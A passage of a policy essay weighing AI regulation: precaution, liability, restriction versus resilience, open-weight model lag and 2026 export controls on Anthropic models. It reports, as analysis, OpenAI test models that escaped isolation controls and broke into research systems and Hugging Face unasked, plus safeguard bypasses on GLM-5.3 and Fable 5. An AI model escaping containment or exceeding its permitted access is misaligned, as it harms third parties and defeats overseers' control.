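Using the technology for a single year has an expected loss of 5 (100 − 0.35 × 300). But if people can learn only by using it and can stop afterwards, they should use it everywhere. They lose 5 on average in the first year, but have a 65% chance of discovering that the technology is safe and gaining 100 in the second. If they can't stop, they should try it in about half the economy. If laboratory tests are just as informative as using it, they should wait a year.

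The two sides can agree on the size of the danger and still disagree about whether government should wait for harm. That depends on whether tests can reveal the harm and whether people can reverse their decision. Gans thinks lab testing works well when a product behaves the same way in the lab as in real use, as a drug mostly does, and badly when the harm depends on how people react. For example, AI might discourage students at first and later give them better, more personal teaching, and a short trial would catch only the first effect.

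Biological weapons are close to the opposite case. Researchers can measure uplift in trials with harmless laboratory tasks, while learning by doing would mean waiting for an attack. We would also learn little from a year without one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, a year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming from 20% to only about 19%. Gans's model overstates the value of learning by doing for such rare events, because in it a single year of full use is enough to learn whether the technology is harmful.

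### Damages before bans?

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares four rules for a technology that may be harmful: a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax on use, and liability after harm occurs. It finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and the ban on research ranks last.

Suppose the first version of a technology brings benefits of 10 but turns out to do harm of 15, so nobody should use it. An improved version would bring benefits of 20 and do the same harm, so it would be worth having. Banning research prevents the improvement and lets people keep using the bad version. Banning use prevents that harm, but also removes any reason to develop the better version. A tax of 15, equal to the harm, makes the first version unprofitable and leaves the improved one profitable.

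Liability has a further advantage when a rival technology might be harmful too. Say the rival brings benefits of 10 and has a 40% chance of doing harm of 15, for an expected harm of 6. The government taxes only technologies that have already proved harmful, so the rival's users pay no tax. Under liability, they would owe damages if the harm appeared, but they can't pay more than the 10 they gained, so they expect to pay 40% of 10, or 4. That is less than the expected harm of 6, but closer to it than the zero they pay under the tax.

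The ranking favours liability partly because Gans doesn't let the government tax a harm that is only suspected. He shows that, under certain assumptions, a tax equal to the expected harm could do as well as any rule, but he considers it politically difficult. He also assumes that victims can identify the cause and that courts can collect the money from both users and developers, which he admits is optimistic. The harm in the model is also never more than twice the benefit of the first version. Gans says much larger harms strengthen the case for bans, since no realistic improvement would make up for them.

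Gans therefore makes a good case for using liability for moderate, traceable harms from a technology that people can stop using, but his ranking provides little support for relying on lawsuits to prevent a pandemic.

### When there may be no second chance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered inventions so destructive that people might not get the chance to learn from a mistake. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

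Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover how to make the bomb. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Punishment wouldn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them today.

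Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with one another. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

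AI matters to this argument because its general-purpose capabilities could make existing weapons easier to build, even if no one invents a new one. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that AI has brought novices close to being able to build a biological weapon.

Bostrom thinks that persuading most people who want to cause mass destruction to give up wouldn't help much. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause devastation, so halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%. A general solution would require governments to watch people closely enough to stop them in time. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

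Bostrom also argues that waiting for proof of the danger could be fatal, because building such a system would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days. A government could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that a tyrant could then use the finished system, and he does not judge whether the protection is worth that danger. A reader commenting on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss how conditional Bostrom's claim is.

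Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that inventions aren't random draws. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies and address the danger there. This seems feasible for some weapons but harder for AI, whose developers don't always know what a model can do until people have used it.

Ćirković also warns that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity because of political persecution. This is a real possibility, but a novel is weak evidence for it. If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers hardly reduces the risk, a moderate increase in their number would hardly raise it either.

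A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's reasoning counts equally against his remedy. A world government or total surveillance might also do permanent damage, and people might not recognise the danger until it was too late to dismantle the system. Bostrom argues that we should take unlikely but irreversible disasters seriously, and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would be one. He does mention smaller measures that avoid most of this problem, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and running background checks on staff in certain laboratories.

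### Preparing before deciding

Winter and Bullock offer a way for government to act early and choose the final rules later. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with AI's military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

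If all four are true, governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Winter and Bullock want developers to report test results and security measures, and later to undergo outside audits. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, better-funded government testing, higher pay for technical staff, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. One proposed American reporting rule, later abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

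They prefer this to detailed rules because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law about home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed AI bill had a training cost threshold of $100 million in addition to its computing threshold. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and would use rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs.

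A government with more power to regulate may use it badly. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They are less careful when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit. They claim that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on such an important change would justify the cost a thousand times over, but a 5% chance of a tiny improvement may be worth very little.

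Preparing also doesn't keep every option open, because even a government with excellent staff can't recall published model weights. Winter and Bullock's plan would let officials see a dangerous release coming, but someone would still need the authority to delay it.

### When is precaution reasonable?

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it proves it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it leaves out the harm a prohibition can do. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the consequences of acting against those of not acting.

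Some scholars defend a stricter approach to catastrophes by treating human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the potential benefits of AI may also be infinite, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that a ban in democracies wouldn't stop research in authoritarian states. If both allowing and restricting AI could lead to infinite losses, the argument can't settle the choice, and a regulator has to go back to comparing probabilities.

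Suppose that testing a model for another six months would cost $500 million in delayed benefits and would have a 50% chance of catching a serious danger if one exists. If the danger could do $100 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the danger exists is above 1% ($500 million divided by half of $100 billion). If the possible harm is only $1 billion, the delay isn't worthwhile unless the danger is certain. If attackers could mostly use a rival's model instead, so that catching the danger prevented only a tenth of the $100 billion in harm, the chance would have to be above 10%.

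Precaution is reasonable when the harm would be very large and hard to reverse, there is a specific reason to think it could happen, and a limited delay would help people discover or prevent it. For example, a developer could reasonably hold back a model's weights while biologists test whether the model helps people make a pathogen. If the tests are reassuring, the developer can still publish the weights.

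If a conceivable disaster were enough to justify a precautionary ban, regulators would have to ban almost anything, since nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. The same standard would forbid delaying a model's release for testing, because the model might have helped someone stop the next pandemic. A regulator can avoid this problem by stating in advance what danger the tests are meant to detect, which results would extend the delay, and when the delay will otherwise end.

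## Should policy restrict models or strengthen defenses?

Even if AI adds harm on balance and private parties won't correct it, a rule is justified only if it would reduce the harm (the fourth premise) and do more good relative to its burdens than milder alternatives (the fifth). Policymakers have two broad approaches, nonproliferation and resilience. With nonproliferation, they try to keep a dangerous capability out of most hands, for example by limiting who may release or use a model. With resilience, they build society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whatever tool caused it, for example by paying for software repairs, backups and disease surveillance.

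### The case against extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, make the case for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to Thompson, who had concluded that AI is abnormal and seemed to support "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson didn't define the word, so Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three marks of an extraordinary measure:

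- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has happened.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customer commits a crime.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale. Kapoor and Narayanan think it could help defenders prepare if done well.

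Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it relies on a single chokepoint. Keeping most countries from getting nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known and a rival state can match a leading model within months. A government serious about nonproliferation would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, and then access to capable hosted ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the effort, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defenses.

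Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that each restriction will lead to a stricter one, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Legislators can evidently settle for a limited restriction, and governments have also reversed restrictions, as they did with encryption software.

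The three marks also describe some measures that Kapoor and Narayanan support, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If a government made screening compulsory, the rule would have two of the marks, because it would apply before an attack and burden suppliers who had done nothing wrong. It is still attractive because it is cheap and covers a step that many attackers would find hard to avoid. The marks are a good reason to ask for more evidence, but a rule's cost and effectiveness matter more than how many marks it has.

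### Resilience takes time and money too

In the early years of the internet, self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at testing and patching. Governments didn't restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

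The comparison with AI is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds an input that crashes a program, and a skilled person usually has to turn the crash into an attack. Recent models can do both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's research, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks worked even though Mozilla is among the best-prepared defenders. Restricting closed models would not have prevented these attacks, but delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would help.

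Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local organisations to act, and the American government isn't good at arranging any of these. A president can restrict a few AI companies without them. Restriction is also more satisfying, because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden.

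This admission weakens their case, because resilience is a better alternative only if somebody pays for it. A regulator should compare a restriction with the defenses that people will probably build, which may be much worse than the ones Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But a government that can't organise a patching programme for hospitals may not run a licensing agency well either.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But if the reason for acting is an externality, this is partly a drawback, because taxpayers and hospitals would pay for protection against harm that developers helped make possible, and developers would have no more reason to be careful than before.

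### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of a restriction depends heavily on how soon attackers can download a substitute. For hacking, the best current estimate is six to seven months, which Barry reported for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave a similar estimate in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, saying that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in defending its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But Britain's AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards on open-weight models hardly hindered its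 tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers simply asked again.

Estimates for general ability vary more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about twice as far behind on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
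| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building complete attacks | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

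Epoch AI's two figures for the lag in general ability come from the same data. Test scores are uncertain, so the group recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which gives a lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

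Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the lag, partly because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, which makes the true gap in ability larger. But a hospital gains no time to prepare from a model that a company hasn't released.

The lag may also be shorter for a determined attacker than for a tester. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a position paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. A model can do better if it works for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on the answers. A model can also do better when connected to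 tools and to other copies of itself. Once somebody has found a good arrangement, others can copy it for free.

These improvements weaken any rule that relies on testing a model before release. Goemans and colleagues would keep such tests but add rules for companies, the systems built on models, and the cloud services that run them. They also recommend resilience alongside these measures.

### What a six-month head start can do

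The value of a six-month lag depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a group of clinics needs nine months to secure its systems once it has a new model, and attackers must wait six months after the closed model appears to download an open-weight equivalent. Both figures are invented, though six months is close to the real lag.

| Who gets the closed model | Attackers have the capability from | Clinics are secure from | Months of exposure |
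|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 |
| Clinics only, for six months | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |
| Nobody, so both sides wait for the open-weight model | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 |

Withholding the model from everyone delays the dangerous period by six months without shortening it. The delay helps if the clinics use the time for something that doesn't require the model, such as making backups. Giving the model to the clinics first removes two thirds of the exposure. Extending their exclusive access beyond six months would achieve nothing, because attackers would have the open-weight model by then.

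If the clinics could do the work in six months instead of nine, a six-month head start would eliminate the exposure. Restriction and resilience therefore work best together. The example assumes that the restriction delays attackers more than defenders, which is the condition Commey identified.

Project Glasswing's defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, but the backlog of unpatched reports shows that fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Models also keep improving. If a new one comes out every six months and the clinics need nine months to respond to each, every new model will arrive before they have finished responding to the previous one.

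### Could restriction leave defenders worse off?

The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that AI would help defenders more than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. They also have more to gain, he says, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. AI adds little for that team but could greatly help the organisations it keeps breaking into.

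Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because developers monitor them and block abuse. Criminals can instead take an open-weight model, remove its safety training, and train it further for hacking. He therefore wants developers to make their best closed models widely available, while monitoring for misuse and responding quickly to it. He wants defenders to use these models to fix familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and accounts protected only by a password.

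This is a better argument against withholding closed models than against controlling access to them, since Saxe's own plan includes monitoring. His claim that attackers will stay away from closed models is also doubtful, as Goemans and colleagues mention that a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, a closed product, in late 2025. His example involves a skilled team, but AI may also let less skilled people break into a clinic when they couldn't before, and the large number of defenders elsewhere does little to protect that clinic.

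Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved existing tactics and that no crisis had arrived. That is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview came out only later that year, so we can infer little from Saxe's assessment about what happens once attackers have them.

Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, makes a similar argument in an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. His main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open-weight model after commercial ones refused to help. The intruder was an OpenAI model that had got around limits on its internet access during a security test. Williamson concludes that AI defense can match AI offense if safety restrictions don't hinder it. He says new rules would at best delay determined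 hackers and could leave defenders at a disadvantage.

A delay can still be worth having, as the clinics show. The Hugging Face case is mainly an argument for giving defenders quick access to a model that will help them. They could use an open-weight model, or developers could approve security teams in advance and remove some of the safeguards for them, although advance approval wouldn't help a company that applied only after an attack had begun.

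The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about the same incident. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model on their own machines and most hospitals don't.

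### OpenAI's plan to do both

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the intrusion. Its policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, says that defenders have a limited opportunity, or "defender's window", to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

OpenAI's blueprint would give defenders advanced AI and also impose duties. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, services that host models, organisations that offer AI products to the public, and users. As evidence, it cites its own failure to contain models that were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face,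 which nobody had told them to attack.

The proposal for open-weight models includes duties on hosting services. Many users rent computing power instead of buying the chips to run a large model, so a hosting service could monitor them for signs of an attack. This wouldn't affect a spy agency with its own data centre, but it might stop some of the casual criminals who gain most from an open release.

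OpenAI has a commercial interest in much of this. It sells a security product, described in its *Daybreak*, and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources. The subsidies will start in the United States, and OpenAI aims for defenders to use them within six months. Water and electricity companies that build their defenses around the product may need to keep paying for it afterwards. Duties on hosting services would also fall on companies that offer rival open-weight models.

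The tiered access that OpenAI favours would also bring it more customers. TechInformed describes an earlier plan, from April, in which OpenAI argued for giving trusted defenders advanced models in tiers, with tighter controls, instead of limiting the models to a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, and the subsidy is aimed at organisations that need help. But that interest is a reason for governments to let defenders spend public money on any suitable model, and on technicians as well as AI.

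### Who gains power?

Jeremy Howard objected that strict rules would keep full models from the public and so concentrate power in a few companies. Staged access has the same problem as licensing. A developer that decides which hospitals, competitors and governments receive its best hacking model has influence over all of them, and it can use the model itself while others wait. A company that isn't chosen might fall behind on security however careful it is.

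But unrestricted release also favors some actors over others. Even when the weights are free, the chips to run them cost money, so whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. The developer of the most popular open-weight model also gains influence over everyone who relies on it. Saxe asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI use in liberal democracies depends on models under the indirect control of the Chinese government, and that those models run commands on important servers. He considers this a greater danger than the help that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers.

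Open-weight models can still spread power more widely by lowering prices. AISI compared the cost of using two models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A small charity or a fraudster with a small budget could afford the cheaper model.

Howard's objection is therefore strongest against restrictions that have no end date and let the developer choose the users. A government could reduce the problem by publishing the criteria for early access, letting excluded organisations appeal, and ending the restriction when a comparable open-weight model appears.

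### Narrow rules first

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says governments should begin with limited rules. He thinks some government action will be necessary because voluntary measures don't bind every company. But he warns that rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, perhaps rightly, and that they often backfire, especially when a technology is changing quickly. He therefore wants rules to be simple, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden necessary.

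He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified. He first wants stronger evidence of an imminent, concrete danger, with enough detail to write a rule that might prevent it. In the meantime, limited rules should help people find out whether such evidence exists.

Evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen might justify restricting its biological knowledge, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide what to do about the same model's programming ability. A rule can address one danger without restricting a general-purpose model's many other uses.

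Amodei's approach works less well if the evidence arrives after an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights. Narrow rules would therefore have to require testing before such decisions as well as reports afterwards. His company would benefit from light rules for now, although it would presumably be among the first to face the stronger ones he says may come.

### Comparing five policies

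The two approaches come down to a handful of practical measures, which affect attackers and defenders differently.

| Policy | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders | Effect on the lag between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little, unless a report reveals useful details | They learn what to prepare for | Doesn't delay attackers, but lets defenders start sooner |
| Testing before release | Developers can block some misuse of hosted models | They get warnings, but may have to wait for the model | Gives defenders a lead only if they get access or results early |
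| Staged access | Delays those who can't get a substitute | Chosen defenders gain and the rest wait | Creates a lead that ends when substitutes arrive |
| Licensing | Delays those who depend on licensed models | They wait too, unless the licence exempts them | May delay both sides equally |
| Defensive spending | Makes attacks less likely to succeed, whatever model they use | They can repair and recover faster | Lets defenders do more with any lead they have |

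Disclosure imposes little burden and supports the other four, since nobody can plan a sensible head start without knowing what a model can do. But a report doesn't fix security flaws, so a clinic without a technician is no safer for knowing that a new model is good at hacking.

Testing costs more, and its reliability depends on who does it. Under one proposal, governments would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Stout objects that the examiners would be paid by the companies they examine, as debt-rating agencies are. The examiners would also need access to private systems and the power to withdraw a certificate, so the arrangement would require more state enforcement than it first appears to. Stout also worries about slowing the spread of defensive tools. Letting defenders use a model while the tests continue would ease that worry, provided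 the model itself stays under control.

Staged access and defensive spending complement each other. In the clinic example, suppose each month of exposure costs $20 million. The clinics need nine months to finish, so a six-month head start leaves three months of exposure, or $60 million of harm. A licence that held back the closed model for longer would prevent none of that harm, because attackers would be using the open-weight substitute. Helping the clinics finish in six months would prevent all of it, and would be worthwhile at any cost below $60 million.

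Licensing, unlike the other policies, could delay the substitutes themselves. If every developer needed permission before publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, the lag might grow from months to years. But an American licensing rule would not bind Z.ai, DeepSeek or the other Chinese developers whose models set the current lag. The Next Web reports that even the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risks don't so far cover open-source ones. Lengthening the lag would require China's agreement, and Saxe doubts that the two governments could cooperate well enough. Without that agreement, licensing would mostly delay American models, including some that defenders want to use.

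## What happened when governments acted on this reasoning?

Of the four cases, the American government's controls on encryption software in the 1990s have had the longest time to show results. People could also get such software abroad, and a licence for AI models would face the same difficulty today. The other three cases are an American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026, the European Union's AI Act, and two Californian bills.

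### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, but criminals can also use it to hide their plans. Until late 1996, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared that hostile governments, terrorists and drug traffickers would use American software to keep secrets from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

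A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an eavesdropper with enough computers can try every possible string. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles that number. From 1992, companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, but not products with the 128-bit keys they could sell at home. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

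The burden fell mostly on people the government had no wish to spy on. Netscape, then the leading browser company, had to make a version of its browser with strong encryption for North America and one with weak encryption for everyone else. People had to show they were entitled to download the strong version, so many Americans used the weak one. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that the controls had made strong encryption harder to obtain in the United States too. It recommended loosening them step by step.

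Determined users had plenty of substitutes. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Officials also let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same programs.

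Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government loosened its export rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it didn't decide whether the rules were lawful.

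By then the government had largely given up restricting encryption exports. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's civilian export controls at the end of 1996, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

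In an article on more recent events, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), security researcher Peter Girnus counts these controls among software restrictions that have generally failed. They did fail to stop anyone willing to install PGP. But PGP was awkward, and most people use whatever protection comes with their software, so the controls probably kept strong encryption from careless criminals abroad for several years. These criminals resemble the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model, whom a restriction delays far more than it delays a spy agency. Most information about whether the NSA learned anything valuable from such criminals is secret.

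The rules did harm even after the government abandoned them. In 2015, 15 years later, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-strength keys. An attacker could trick both sides of a connection into using one, break it and read the traffic. The rules were meant to weaken the protection of America's enemies, but they left this flaw in software that the general public used.

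### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A report by Amazon researchers apparently prompted the order. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that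 its safeguards should have blocked. Officials seem to have feared that foreign intelligence services would gain access to the model's underlying hacking ability.

The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Netscape's two browsers were a milder case of a rule about foreigners taking something away from Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software risked interruptions even if all their staff were American. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier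 model.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

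Mayer Brown raises several difficulties with this.

- Officials had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the code, isn't an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.
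- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, for any purpose.

The firm did think the public record supported the worry about foreign intelligence services. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allows.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, selected defenders could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. This was in effect a defender-first release, although Anthropic was still negotiating access for its remaining partners, including foreign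 ones, when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Who was right about the order?

The government gave only a brief explanation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risk that they would reach the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reports that he also described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters listed Anthropic's promises, including to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

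Anthropic said the danger had been small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which came from a Chinese company the order didn't cover. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the reported weakness added almost nothing to what people could already do with other models.

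Anthropic's tests address only the weakness that Amazon found. A method that unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking ability would have been much more serious, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that somebody will probably find one eventually. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department hasn't published the evidence behind the order, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew of a larger danger.

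The most concrete security gain was a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, including some from people trying to fix their own software. Anthropic might well have built the filter if the government had simply asked.

Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law letting the government block a release through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would stop every developer from releasing anything. Since then it has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating such weaknesses. The proposed scale would measure how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the technique. The first measure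 is marginal risk, and by Anthropic's account the June weakness would have scored close to zero on it.

Outside critics disagreed about the motive for the order. Kahn reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and some people saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. He noted that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its models as dangerous.

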